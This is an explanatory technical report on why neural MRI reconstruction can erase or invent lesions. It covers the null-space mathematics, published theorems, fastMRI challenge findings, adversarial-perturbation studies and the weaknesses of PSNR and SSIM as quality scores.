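The energy of a very narrow lesion spreads evenly over k-space, so the share of it that the scanner captures equals the share of lines it measures. A wide lesion has most of its energy near the centre, where the scanner measures every line. The skipped lines mainly contain its edges and internal detail, so a network is more likely to change its outline than to remove it. Only the lesion's width in the direction in which lines are skipped matters, so how well the scanner records a thin, elongated lesion may depend on its orientation.

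Halving a lesion's contrast halves the trace it leaves in the measurements, but does not change these shares or the noise. The sampling pattern also matters, because the signal from a fine, regular texture can fall entirely into evenly spaced gaps between samples.

Even a clear trace of a lesion may not show up in the residual, because the residual adds up mismatches over the whole scan. At 8×, the scanner records 40 lines of 320 points, or 12,800 values. Suppose that each contains noise with standard deviation σ, and that a lesion of 4 by 4 pixels has a contrast of 5σ. Its energy is 16 × 25σ² = 400σ², of which about 94σ² falls on measured lines. If a network erases this lesion and gets everything else right, the squared residual rises from about 12,800σ² to 12,894σ². Noise alone makes it vary by about 113σ² from one scan to the next, so the rise would go unnoticed. A test for this lesion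 in this place could detect it easily, because the trace is nearly ten times as strong as the noise, but someone would have to suspect the lesion first to run that test.

### Weighing the trace against the prior

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal method would combine a weak trace with a prior:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

The probability of an image given the data is proportional to how well the image explains the data, multiplied by how common such images are. The standard reconstruction formula adds a data term and a penalty R(x). Bhadra and colleagues explain that the image that minimizes this sum is the most probable one if the penalty reflects how rare each image is.

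Suppose that a lesion occurs in 1 of 1,000 patients, and that a patient's measurements are 50 times as likely if the lesion is present as if it is absent. The odds that the lesion is present then rise from 1:999 to 50:999, a probability of 50/1,049, or 4.8 per cent. The right-hand column of the table gives the results for a lesion that occurs in 1 of 20 patients and produces equally strong evidence.

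| | Rare lesion (1 in 1,000) | Common lesion (1 in 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given the data | 4.8% | 72% |
| Average of the possible images | lesion at 4.8% of its contrast | lesion at 72% of its contrast |
| Most probable image | no lesion | lesion |
| At least one of three random draws | lesion in 14% of cases | lesion in 98% of cases |

The 14 per cent comes from 1 − 0.952³. A network trained to minimise squared differences approximates the average of the images that could fit the measurements, while a diffusion model draws from them at random.

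About 95 per cent of patients with these measurements do not have the rare lesion, so the method is working correctly when it leaves the lesion out. But a radiologist might well order another scan for a 5 per cent chance of a tumour, and the most probable image does not show that chance.

The example is misleading in one respect, because it treats the network as though it had learned how common each disease is. Networks mostly learn local texture, meaning which edges, spots and gradients tend to occur next to one another. A rare tumour may consist of patterns that are common in healthy tissue, in which case the rarity of the diagnosis need not make the network more likely to remove it. Conversely, a common disease could look unusual in one patient. The risk depends on how often the local pattern occurs in such surroundings, which disease statistics don't record.

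Iagaru and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained networks to enlarge coarse images of handwritten digits, but left every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. The network trained without noise reconstructed the missing digits accurately, and the team found no hallucinations in the first 100 test images. A network trained with noisy images made clear mistakes, such as turning a 4 into a 9. So the networks could assemble unfamiliar digits from familiar strokes when the data were precise enough, but failed when noise made the data ambiguous. Digits are much simpler than brains, and studies that train networks only on healthy scans test the point more directly.

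### Detail transfer

*The troublesome kernel* (the word "kernel" is another name for the null space) contains a series of theorems about reconstruction methods of any design. One concerns *detail transfer*, in which a method copies a detail from an image it knows into one where the detail does not belong. Let Ψ be the method, x an image and d a detail, and assume that:

- the detail leaves almost no trace, ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ
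- the method is accurate when the detail is present, so that its error on x + d is at most δ
- the method is stable, meaning that a change in the measurements changes the output by at most L times as much.

Now let the method reconstruct x without the detail, from measurements Ax + e with noise e no larger than δ. These measurements differ from those of x + d by at most 2δ, so the outputs differ by at most 2Lδ. Since the output for x + d was correct to within δ,

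‖Ψ(Ax + e) − (x + d)‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ

For a detail of size 1, with δ = 0.01 and L = 5, the output lies within 0.11 of the wrong image, so it contains a detail that is not in the true image.

The same argument applies to erasing a lesion. Let x be the true image of a patient with a lesion and x + d the same image without it, so adding d removes the lesion. If the lesion barely changes the measurements, a stable method that accurately reconstructs the healthy image must also remove the lesion from the patient's reconstruction.

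Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated detail transfer with a brain image to which they had added two artificial details, a Mickey Mouse figure and a thumb. The Mickey Mouse figure lay in the null space, while the thumb left a strong trace in the measurements. They trained a network to reconstruct this image accurately from a fifth of its k-space data, then gave it measurements of the brain without either detail. The reconstruction contained the Mickey Mouse figure but not the thumb.

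### Accuracy against stability

A network could avoid transferring the detail if it reconstructed both images correctly, but then it would have to be unstable. Suppose that x and x′ have measurements no more than η apart, and that the method reconstructs each with an error below η. Gottschling and colleagues prove that, near these measurements, the method can amplify small changes by a factor of at least

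(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

If the images differ by 1 and η is 0.01, the factor is 98. The method must produce very different images from nearly identical data, so a little noise can switch its output from one image to the other.

They also prove that noise of this kind has a probability above zero, and on this basis call hallucinations "not rare events". This claim goes further than the theorem supports, because a probability above zero can still be tiny. They do show that the probability can be close to 1 for certain random noise with a small average offset, but noise in a scanner need not be like this. In one of their examples, however, ordinary random noise with no offset made a network called DeepMRI-net remove a feature from an image reconstructed from a third of the k-space data.

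Another of their theorems shows that good test scores alone cannot guarantee that a method will not hallucinate. It applies to any finite set of images that a stable method reconstructs well, which may include the whole training set and the whole test set. If some detail leaves a small enough trace in the measurements, there are infinitely many larger collections of images that contain this set and on which the method usually hallucinates. This differs from ordinary overfitting because the method may perform well on every image anyone has tested. But the proof constructs the larger collections specially, and images of real patients need not resemble them, so the theorem does not predict how a particular product will behave.

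Gottschling and colleagues point out that these results typically do not apply to compressed sensing if the sampling satisfies a condition called the robust null space property. Roughly, this means that no sparse image lies close to the null space, so two sparse images cannot have nearly the same measurements. This protection applies only to images that are sparse.

### How large an error is unavoidable?

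Some images that fit the data are plainly not pictures of a body. Iagaru and colleagues therefore consider only realistic images, and define the *feasible set* of a measurement y as

F_y = {realistic images x such that y = Ax + e for some noise e smaller than ε}

The *diameter* of this set is the distance between its two most different members. The largest diameter over all possible measurements is the *worst-case kernel size*.

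In the four-pixel example, suppose the only realistic images are those with a single spot at pixel 1 or pixel 3. They differ by (1, 0, −1, 0), so the diameter is √2, or about 1.41. Any single output must be at least half this distance from one of them. The blend (5.5, 5, 5.5, 5) is at this minimum distance, 0.71, from both, but is not realistic. A method that returns only realistic images must return one of the two, so its error is 1.41 for one of the two patients.

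The general results follow the same reasoning. Half the worst-case kernel size is a lower limit on the worst error of any method. If a method always returns realistic images that fit the data, the full kernel size is an upper limit on its error. In *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025), Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues prove a similar lower limit for the average error. Researchers can calculate this limit from sample images before they train a network. The paper demonstrates it on microscope and satellite images.

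Iagaru and colleagues call the transfer of small details "inevitable" under either of two conditions. The first is that the method returns a single realistic image that fits the data, or several that are nearly alike. The second is that its output barely changes under any noise up to the allowed level. In both cases, some image in the feasible set differs from the output by at least half the set's diameter. If that image is the true one, the method has hallucinated. Training a network on noisy data to make it more stable therefore does not by itself protect against hallucination. The result covers details of any size below half the diameter, so they are small only if the feasible set is narrow. A method can avoid the first condition by returning several clearly different images, which is the idea behind repeated sampling as a safeguard.

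If the true image and a false one both predict measurements within ε of y, their predictions are at most 2ε apart, so the difference d between the images must satisfy ‖Ad‖ ≤ 2ε. This limit makes a large tumour hard to remove from an image that fits the data, but it does not prevent the loss of the faint lesion from the residual calculation, because ε has to allow for the noise in the whole scan.

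These results have two limits when applied to rare disease. First, "inevitable" means that at least one possible patient would receive a wrong image, and the results don't estimate how many real patients would. Mai and colleagues similarly warn that the mathematical mechanisms in their review show that a local error can go unrecorded, "not that it commonly does". Second, the calculated diameter depends on which images are considered realistic. In practice, researchers use a collection of scans, and if it contains no example of a rare lesion, the diameter doesn't account for that lesion and may be too small.

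### Pasting a lesion into the null space

Iagaru and colleagues first searched more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI for pairs that would give the same measurements, to within noise, in an accelerated scan. They simulated the scans, but even the closest pairs differed by more than noise. This is not surprising, because two people's brains differ in thousands of ways that a scan can record, while the ambiguity that matters is between possible images of one brain that differ only in a small region.

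They therefore devised a way to test a particular detail in a reconstruction z:

1. Check that z looks realistic and fits the measurements.
2. Take a detail, such as a cyst, from another scan and position it over the region of interest. Subtract z from it there to obtain the change d that would replace the existing tissue with the cyst.
3. Keep only the null-space part of d, add it to z, and blend the edges.

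The new image fits the measurements almost as well as z did, with small errors from the blending. If it looks realistic and clearly shows the cyst, the scan cannot rule the cyst out. If the cyst is badly distorted, most of it would have shown up in the measurements, so the radiologist has good reason to trust its absence. The procedure can also replace an abnormality with normal tissue to test whether the network might have invented it. It requires the raw data and an exact description of the scanner's sampling, and someone has to choose which detail to test.

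The team combined the coil images of each fastMRI brain slice into one image and simulated a single-coil scan at 8× acceleration, with evenly spaced lines and 22 lines at the centre. The network was a standard U-Net. They added blood vessels to one image, removed some from another, and replaced a ventricle, one of the brain's fluid-filled chambers. They also pasted in a mass and a pineal cyst, a usually harmless pocket of fluid near the centre of the brain. Experts had labelled both abnormalities in fastMRI+, a set of annotations for the fastMRI collection.

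The altered vessels, the ventricle and the cyst all looked realistic, and the cyst closely resembled the original, but none of these changes appeared in the network's reconstructions. If the image with the cyst had been the true one, the network would have missed the cyst. Much of the mass, however, showed up in the measurements, so its null-space part looked quite unlike the original. A method that fits the data therefore could not produce the original mass where there was none. It was unclear whether the distorted version could pass for real tissue. If it could, the network's failure to show it would also be a serious omission.

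The cyst disappeared partly because of how the team made the image. They removed nearly all of the cyst's trace from the measurements before giving them to the network, so the network received almost the same input with and without the cyst and could hardly have produced different outputs. The experiment shows that a realistic cyst can be almost invisible to this type of scan, but not how often a network would erase a naturally occurring cyst, whose trace would still be in the data.

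The error in the ventricle example was also consistent. When the team repeated the reconstruction with ten different samples of noise, the outputs in the region of the ventricle differed from the first by no more than about 1 per cent of the size of the missing detail. A radiologist who repeated the scan and got the same picture would have no reason to doubt it.

In a larger test, the researchers swapped the ventricles in 2,000 scans and kept the 1,686 pairs that met their criteria for similar measurements and acceptable reconstructions. The worst error within a pair was usually of the same order as the difference between the two images, and rarely as low as half that difference, the theoretical minimum. The network typically produced a ventricle that matched neither image.

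### More coils and lower acceleration

The single-coil scan at 8× is a much harsher test than most hospital scans, which use many coils and lower acceleration. If the coils together leave no strict null space, Haldar's theorem confines every pixel, and every difference between pixels, to a finite interval. Whether an abnormality can vanish then depends on how wide that interval is.

In the earlier example with two coils and four pixels, suppose that the combined error in the coils' readings of pixels 1 and 3 is at most 0.1. If each coil picks up its distant pixel at half strength, Haldar's formula gives the difference between the pixels to within 0.28, which is easily precise enough to locate a spot of height 1. If each coil picks up its distant pixel at 90 per cent strength, the uncertainty grows to 1.41, and the data are no longer enough to tell which pixel is brighter. The theorems of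 Gottschling and colleagues also apply in that case, because they require only that a detail's trace in the measurements be small, not zero.

Lower acceleration strengthens a lesion's trace in the measurements. For the four-pixel-wide lesion in the table of measured shares, reducing acceleration from 8× to 4× nearly doubles the measured share, from 24 to 44 per cent. With ordinary random noise, doubling the energy of a trace typically squares the strength of the evidence. In the Bayesian example, doubling the energy would make the data 2,500 times as likely with the lesion as without it, instead of 50 times. The probability of the rare lesion would rise from 4.8 to 71 per cent, and the most probable image would include it.

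At 2× acceleration with well-placed coils, the measurements determine nearly the whole image, and noise is the main source of ambiguity. Many products also remove noise, and that step can still erase a lesion whose effect on the measurements is weaker than the noise. Thicker slices or a longer scan would help by raising the signal relative to the noise, whereas adding the missing lines of k-space helps most with small lesions with good contrast.

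## When have research systems lost or invented tissue?

Researchers have seen neural reconstruction erase a bone spur, hide a torn meniscus and draw blood vessels that did not exist. They could identify these errors because nearly all the studies used retrospective undersampling, which left them with a reference scan of the same slice. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and tested research networks rather than products, so they are good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often it happens in hospitals today.

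### The 2019 knee challenge

The organisers of fastMRI held a public competition in 2019, which Knoll, Murrell and colleagues describe in *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (2020). All 33 entries used neural networks to reconstruct images from raw knee data with three-quarters or seven-eighths of the lines deleted. The organisers scored the images by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern with the reference scan and equals 1 for a perfect match. Seven radiologists then ranked the four best entries in each track by overall image quality.

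In one knee, the reference scan showed a subtle osteophyte, a small outgrowth of bone, just beneath the cartilage. None of the four best entries at 4× acceleration showed it, although the data came from 15 coils. At 8×, a tear in a meniscus, one of the pads of cartilage in the knee joint, was too unclear to recognise in all four entries. Meniscal tears are among the most common findings in knee MRI, so rarity is unlikely to explain that loss.

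Knoll and colleagues caution that any reconstruction method might have lost the osteophyte at 4×. This is plausible, since a very narrow structure leaves only a weak trace at 4×, but the competition could not test it because nobody entered a compressed-sensing reconstruction. The radiologists had little warning from the images. They rated their diagnostic confidence on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and the four entries at 4× averaged between 1.9 and 2.0. At 8× the averages ranged from 2.3 to 3.1, so the radiologists were at least aware that those images were worse.

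The ranking could not reveal the missing osteophyte because every entry had lost it. At 4× acceleration, the SSIM scores of the top four entries differed by less than 1 per cent. Three radiologists put the lowest-ranked entry first and the other four put it last, which suggests that their choices reflected personal preferences in image quality.

All the leading networks handled a knee with a metal implant at 8× acceleration, even though the metal distorts the image around it. This was reassuring because some researchers had feared that networks would behave erratically when anatomy differed greatly from the training scans. However, an implant strongly changes the measurements, so this result is only weak evidence that the networks would preserve a faint lesion.

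### The 2020 brain challenge

In the second competition, which used brain scans, six radiologists ranked the entries by how well they depicted the abnormality in the reference scan, a more useful criterion than the first competition's (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020, *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*). A neuroradiologist had chosen six cases for each track, including tumours, strokes and the after-effects of surgery. The 4× cases were mostly subtle and the 8× cases more obvious. In a third track, the transfer track, entrants had to reconstruct 4× scans from GE and Philips machines using networks trained only on Siemens data.

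Eight groups submitted 19 entries, and the radiologists reviewed the three with the highest SSIM in each track. At 4×, these entries usually depicted the abnormalities well, and the radiologists often struggled to tell the entries apart. At 8×, the entries smoothed away fine detail. Several radiologists said they would not accept any of the images at 8× or in the transfer track.

The team published one example of an invention from each track:

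| Track | What the network added | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | a blood vessel | possibly a reaction to surgical staples, whose metal disturbs the magnetic field |
| 8× | a bright line resembling a fluid-filled cleft | the edges of a nearby mass were also blurred |
| Transfer, 4× | a groove in the brain's surface, or a large vessel | the network had never trained on this maker's scans |

Muckley and colleagues report that some networks also "morphed an abnormality into a more normal brain structure", such as a vessel or a sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface). In at least one case, an early part of the network seems to have created an artefact that later parts turned into something that looked like normal anatomy. The team gives no count of such cases, so the challenge does not provide an error rate.

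The networks that produced the false vessel and the false cleft were both finalists that used unrolled networks with a data-consistency step. Across all 18 cases, SSIM generally matched the readers' preferences, and the finalist with the best score also received the best average rank in 16 of them. But the affected images still had high SSIM scores, despite the few small areas where a network had drawn the wrong structure.

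Much of the trouble in the transfer track came from a difference in how scanners save their data. Siemens and Philips files contain extra samples along each line of k-space, which GE scanners discard before saving. Failing to adjust for this could lower a network's SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4. GE also produces one type of brain image differently, which the networks had to handle. Neither difference is related to disease, but a hospital that installed such a network without checking its data format could get much worse images than the published scores suggest.

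All of these results come from full scans with some of the data deleted to simulate a faster scan. In a real scan, the signal fades while the scanner reads several lines after one pulse, and a shorter scan may distribute this fading differently over k-space. Muckley and colleagues therefore recommended repeating the tests with scans that were actually fast before using the methods on patients.

### How far did the radiologists agree?

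Muckley and colleagues measured agreement among the six readers with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W averaged 0.457 at 4×, 0.386 at 8× and 0.781 in the transfer track. Mai and colleagues cite the two lower figures as evidence that agreement between readers is weak.

For m readers who rank n entries without ties, the formula is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

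Each entry's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. With six readers and three entries, W is S/72.

Muckley and colleagues attribute the low values mainly to two entries that were almost identical in quality, but the readers must sometimes have disagreed about the winner as well. If all six readers chose the same winner and split evenly over the other two entries, the rank totals would be 6, 15 and 15, so S would be 54 and W would be 0.75. The averages were lower, at 0.457 and 0.386.

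However, these figures describe readers' preferences between reconstructions, not their diagnoses. When Muckley and colleagues re-examined the cases in which the rankings diverged, the main abnormality was usually about equally visible in all three images. Six readers could produce a low W even if they all agreed that a tumour was present. W could also be 1 when all three images had lost the same small lesion, because the readers would only have to rank the images in the same order.

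### Brain scans at up to 100×

Radmanesh, Muckley and colleagues (2022), a group that included several members of the fastMRI team, later tried to find the highest useful acceleration in *Exploring the Acceleration Limits of Deep Learning Variational Network–based Two-dimensional Brain MRI*. They trained a large unrolled network on 5,847 brain scans and tested it at accelerations of up to 100×. Radiologists judged a sample of 69 scans. They considered all 69 good enough for general diagnosis at up to 4×, and 65 (94 per cent) good enough for possible use in screening at up to 14×.

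The 14× figure is based on radiologists' judgments of whether image quality was sufficient for screening, not on a count of the abnormalities that were preserved. Erasing an abnormality could do particular harm in screening, because a person without symptoms who gets a normal result has little reason to come back for another scan.

The team's own model card, *Zero-filled Skipped Connection Network (ZSNET) for 2D Brain MRI Reconstruction*, names the danger. It lists blurring, possible hallucinations and "pseudonormalization" among the network's limitations at high acceleration. Pseudonormalisation means that diseased tissue comes out looking healthy, so it is a form of erasure. The card also warns that SSIM and PSNR do not fully separate images fit for diagnosis from those fit only for screening. (PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the brightest value in an image with the average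 squared error. It is measured in decibels, and 10 more decibels mean a tenth of the error.)

An earlier study of six patients, *Properties of 2D MR image reconstructions with deep neural networks* (Muckley, Murrell and colleagues, 2022), gives a rough idea of the acceleration at which images become unreliable. Abnormalities were only mildly affected at up to 8×. Above 20×, where the scanner measures only central lines of k-space, they changed so much that the images were useless for diagnosis. The two patients illustrated had a large area of swelling and a tumour. Findings of that size leave a strong trace in the measurements, so they could remain visible at 8× even though a small osteophyte was lost at 4×.

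The design of the network matters as well as the acceleration. In *Exploring the Hallucination Risk of Deep Generative Models in MR Image Recovery* (2019), Edupuganti, Mardani and colleagues studied a generative network trained on knee scans from 19 patients. They had it produce 1,000 different reconstructions from the same undersampled data, all consistent with the measurements, and calculated how much each pixel varied. Both the variation and the error rose when they increased the undersampling from twofold to fivefold, and when they gave more weight to the adversarial part of the training loss.

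They concluded that major hallucinations were quite unlikely at conservative settings. They based this on the small variation between reconstructions, not on a search for lost lesions. If a network removed the same lesion from all 1,000 reconstructions, there would be no variation at that spot.

### Tiny changes that ruin an image

Other studies have tested how much a reconstruction changes when the measurements change slightly. In image recognition, a change to a photograph that is too small for people to notice can make a network mistake a cat for a fire engine. Antun, Renna and colleagues looked for the same weakness in six reconstruction networks, four for MRI and two for CT, in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019).

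They used an optimisation program to find a harmful change, called an *adversarial perturbation*. Let f be the network, y the measurements and r a small change to the image. The program looks for the r that makes the following as large as possible:

½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

The first term rewards a large change in the reconstruction, and the second penalises a large change in the input. The program starts from a random r and improves it step by step, with full access to the network.

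Three of the MRI networks were highly sensitive to small perturbations. In Deep MRI, a network trained on heart scans, a perturbation too faint to see produced false structures that a doctor could not easily dismiss. Larger perturbations, still almost invisible, made the image unrecognisable. The team also placed a small heart symbol in a brain image and attacked AUTOMAP, which learns the whole conversion from k-space to image. As the perturbation grew, the symbol faded and then disappeared.

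In two further tests, the researchers left out the perturbations. They added card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to images to check whether small details survived, and they gave the networks more measurements than in training. The results for the MRI networks were:

| Network | Training scans | Added details | With more measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | brain | preserved | test not possible |
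| DAGAN | brain | heavily blurred | worse image |
| MRI-VN | knee | partly blurred | no improvement |
| Deep MRI | heart | preserved | better image |

Deep MRI was among the networks most sensitive to tiny perturbations, yet it preserved the added details best. Antun and colleagues noticed more generally that networks that did very well on one of these tests tended to do badly on the other. This fits the trade-off between accuracy and stability that Gottschling and colleagues proved.

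The team concluded that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods" for image reconstruction. They also wrote that harmful artefacts might or might not be rare, and that finding out would require large statistical tests. Physics World reported the work in 2020 under a more sweeping headline, *AI-reconstructed medical images can't be trusted*.

### Classical methods are vulnerable too

Antun and colleagues had also run compressed-sensing methods on the perturbed data, and these were hardly affected. But the team had designed each perturbation to harm a particular network. Two groups pointed out that a fair comparison also needs perturbations designed to harm the compressed-sensing methods.

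Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 25 networks on tasks that included fastMRI reconstruction, and compared them with total variation minimisation, a classical method with proven stability. For each method, they searched for the noise, up to a fixed level, that caused the greatest error. In every task, they found networks that withstood this worst-case noise at least as well as total variation did. With random noise at medium or high levels, the networks did better than total variation.

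Genzel and colleagues attribute some of the earlier problems to training on data without noise. Adding random noise to the training measurements made their own networks much more stable. Noise-free training can't explain all of the earlier results, because AUTOMAP's training data included noise. Adding noise may also cause errors on unfamiliar images. In the digit experiment by Iagaru and colleagues, the network that got unfamiliar digits wrong was the one trained with noise.

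In the other reply, *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) tested four methods of reconstructing multi-coil MRI at 4× acceleration on ten knee images from fastMRI: a U-Net, an unrolled variational network (VarNet), wavelet-based compressed sensing, and a scan-specific network. They computed perturbations against each method and applied every perturbation to all four.

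Every method was vulnerable to perturbations designed for it. Perturbations designed for the U-Net did relatively little harm to compressed sensing, as Antun and colleagues had found for their networks, but those designed for compressed sensing also did little harm to the U-Net. The experiment does not establish which method is most stable, because the search for a worst-case perturbation can miss the true worst case, and may miss it by more for one method than for another.

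Darestani and colleagues also examined small abnormalities in real scans, which matter more for diagnosis. The neural networks recovered these better than compressed sensing did. In general, the methods with the best overall image quality also preserved fine detail best. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute against going back to older software at the same acceleration. But it concerns average performance on the abnormalities in one data set, and a method that is better on average can still lose a particular kind of lesion.

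### The 2026 attack

In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (February 2026), Buğday, Saeys and Peck described an attack that inserts a chosen false detail. Earlier attacks aimed to make the error as large as possible. The researchers drew a short white line in the middle of the network's normal output and used the result as a target. They then searched for a perturbation that makes the network reproduce the line while leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

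The team attacked a U-Net and a VarNet, both already trained on fastMRI. The table compares images before and after the attack. The input columns compare the zero-filled images, where a person would look for signs of tampering, and the output columns compare the network's reconstructions.

| Network and scans | Input PSNR | Output PSNR | Output SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 55.6 dB | 34.2 dB | 0.95 |
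| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 50.4 dB | 28.5 dB | 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 61.7 dB | 26.0 dB | 0.68 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.7 dB | 31.7 dB | 0.93 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.1 dB | 41.7 dB | 0.98 |

Input SSIM was close to 1 throughout, so the perturbations were practically invisible, but the reconstructions changed much more. On brain scans, the average squared difference grew roughly 70-fold between input and output for the VarNet and several thousandfold for the U-Net. The damage often spread well beyond the inserted line. Some brain images showed what looked like extra sulci, and in some knee images the joint changed shape.

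Buğday and colleagues also tested a simple way to detect attacks by comparing the network's image with a total variation reconstruction of the same data. The comparison scores for attacked and normal scans overlapped almost completely, so the method was of no use.

These results show that certain small changes to the input can greatly alter the images produced by two widely used research networks. They are weaker evidence about diagnosis, because the team inserted lines rather than lesions and judged the realism of the distortions themselves, without a radiologist. Researchers could use the same method to try to erase a lesion by targeting an image without it, but these experiments did not test that.

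### Could ordinary scanner noise do the same?

Buğday and colleagues suggest that harmful perturbations may arise spontaneously from noise, but their experiments don't test this. Their attack starts with random noise of the permitted size and adjusts it over 150 steps, and they don't report how the networks responded to unadjusted noise of that size.

The adjustment matters so much because it concentrates in one direction what random noise spreads over many. In the earlier example, a scan has 12,800 measured values, each containing random noise with standard deviation σ. The total size of this noise, the square root of the sum of its squares, is about 113σ, but it typically amounts to only σ in any one of 12,800 independent directions. An attacker can put the whole 113σ into the direction to which the network is most sensitive. If this perturbation is spread evenly across the measurements,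 it changes none of them by more than noise commonly does. Yet it is about 113 times as strong as typical noise in that direction, so a scanner will never produce it by chance.

The same reasoning explains why no method withstands every attack. The faint 4-by-4-pixel lesion in the residual example added a signal of about 9.7σ to the measurements. An attacker could cancel that signal with a change less than a tenth the size of the total noise, and no software could then recover the lesion from the data.

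Noise can still be dangerous if a much weaker perturbation is enough to make a network drop a lesion. Suppose a change of 2σ in one particular direction is enough, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single measurement. Ordinary noise will then make the network drop the lesion in about 2 per cent of scans. To learn anything about patients from an attack, researchers therefore have to compare the total size of the perturbation with σ. Comparing it with the brightness of the image, or with the total noise, makes the perturbation seem more likely to occur than it is.

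Direct tests with random noise have mostly been reassuring. Genzel and colleagues found all their networks remarkably robust to it, and worst-case noise caused much larger errors than random noise for total-variation reconstruction as well as for the networks. But they measured error over the whole image, which can stay low when one small structure disappears. There is also at least one counterexample, in which Gottschling and colleagues made DeepMRI-net lose a feature with ordinary random noise.

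Darestani and colleagues mention failing coils, magnet drift, badly adjusted gradient fields and patient movement as sources of disturbance in a scanner. These can affect many measurements in a coordinated way, so the calculation for random noise does not apply to them. Measuring how much harm they do requires experiments with realistic motion and faults. Worst-case attacks cannot measure it, because these disturbances are not designed to exploit a network's weakest point.

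### Searching for details that a network loses

An attack that changes the patient's anatomy instead of the noise is more relevant to missed abnormalities. In *Addressing the False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (2020), Cheng, Calivá and colleagues searched for small added features that a trained network failed to reconstruct, and then retrained the network on such features. Buğday and colleagues reproduce one of the Cheng group's knee images, in which the reconstruction removed the evidence of a real meniscal tear.

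This search looks for details that are visible in the reference scan, so a radiologist can understand what it means if the network loses one, whereas an optimised noise pattern may never occur. The search can also find weaknesses that a random sample of patients would miss. When Darestani and colleagues added small artificial features to images, every method, including compressed sensing, had trouble in particular regions.

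Retraining can teach a network to make better use of a weak trace of a feature. But if the feature lies almost entirely in the null space, detail transfer means that a network retrained to stop erasing it will start adding it to images where it is absent. A fair test of retraining therefore has to count false additions as well as recovered details.

Small artificial features also differ from disease. A dot or short line has sharp edges and uniform brightness, while a tumour may have a blurry border and change the tissue around it. A system that reconstructs artificial features correctly is more likely to reconstruct disease correctly, but is not guaranteed to.

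### Do networks need to have seen disease?

One might naturally expect a network trained on healthy people to make every patient's scan look healthy. After the 2019 challenge, Knoll and colleagues suggested testing this by separating scans with abnormalities from those without, then training on one group and testing on the other.

In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2024), Lin and Heckel used the fastMRI+ labels to train networks only on images without labelled abnormalities. These networks reconstructed the abnormalities about as accurately as networks whose training had included them.

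Other experiments make this result less surprising. Deep MRI was trained on hearts, but it also reproduced a letter and a playing card. Radmanesh and colleagues found that their brain network could produce images quite unlike its training scans, even at 100× acceleration, though it performed worse on knees. When Darestani and colleagues trained networks on brains and tested them on knees, the networks lost accuracy, but compressed sensing with settings tuned on brains lost about as much. These results support the view that networks mostly learn local texture, not whole organs.

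Very narrow training can cause a network to remove details. One CT network that Antun and colleagues tested was trained only on images of ellipses, and it removed all the added letters and symbols. Scans of healthy people contain far more varied local patterns than ellipses do.

A 2023 experiment appears to support the opposite conclusion. In *Effect of pathology on quantitative metrics of image reconstruction*, Chen, Johnson and Lui trained separate VarNets for accelerations from 2× to 12× and tested them on 1,001 brain scans with fastMRI+ labels. They compared the error inside each box that an expert had drawn around an abnormality with the error in a random box of the same size elsewhere in the slice. As acceleration rose, the squared error grew faster in the boxes with abnormalities. SSIM was similar in both kinds of box at low acceleration, but beyond 6× it fell rapidly in those with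 abnormalities. Chen and colleagues concluded that networks may remove pathology at high acceleration.

The two findings are compatible. Lin and Heckel varied the training scans while keeping the abnormalities the same, whereas Chen and colleagues used one training set and compared abnormal tissue with other tissue. That training set of 3,715 scans had no expert labels, was not limited to healthy people, and probably contained many abnormalities. So the larger errors in abnormal tissue may not result from a lack of disease in training. Tumours and surgical cavities have strong edges and sharp contrasts, which are hard to reconstruct from few measurements whatever their cause. Chen and colleagues also saw large errors in some regions without labelled abnormalities, especially at the edges of the image. Comparing abnormal tissue with healthy regions of similar contrast and complexity would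 help to separate the two explanations.

If complexity is the main cause, adding more diseased patients to the training set will help less than measuring more lines. This conclusion is most certain for abnormalities that are common in fastMRI+. It is less certain for a rare disease whose texture resembles neither healthy tissue nor common lesions, and losing such a disease in reconstruction would barely change an average over hundreds of labelled boxes.

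## Why is it hard to prove that rare abnormalities survive?

Every stage of testing relies on averages, which make the loss of a rare abnormality hard to detect. The usual image scores average over all the pixels of a scan, and trials average over patients and diseases, so an error in one small spot in one patient out of thousands barely changes the result. Suitable test scans are also scarce, and once a fast scan has replaced the full one, there is no reference to compare it with.

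### PSNR and SSIM

Researchers usually judge a reconstruction by PSNR, SSIM or both. PSNR depends on the highest brightness in the reference scan (max) and the mean squared error (MSE) between the two images:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(max² / MSE)

PSNR is 34 dB when the typical error, the square root of the MSE, is 2 per cent of the maximum brightness. Squaring removes the sign of each error, so deleting a bright lesion lowers PSNR exactly as much as adding errors of the same size to healthy tissue.

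SSIM compares the images window by window. For a window a in the reconstruction and the same window b in the reference scan, it is

SSIM = [(2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window and σ² is its variance. The covariance σ_ab is high when the two windows contain the same pattern. The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the denominator away from zero. Zbontar and colleagues use windows of 7 by 7 pixels and set c₁ = (0.01L)² and c₂ = (0.03L)², where L is the maximum brightness. The SSIM of the image is the average over all windows.

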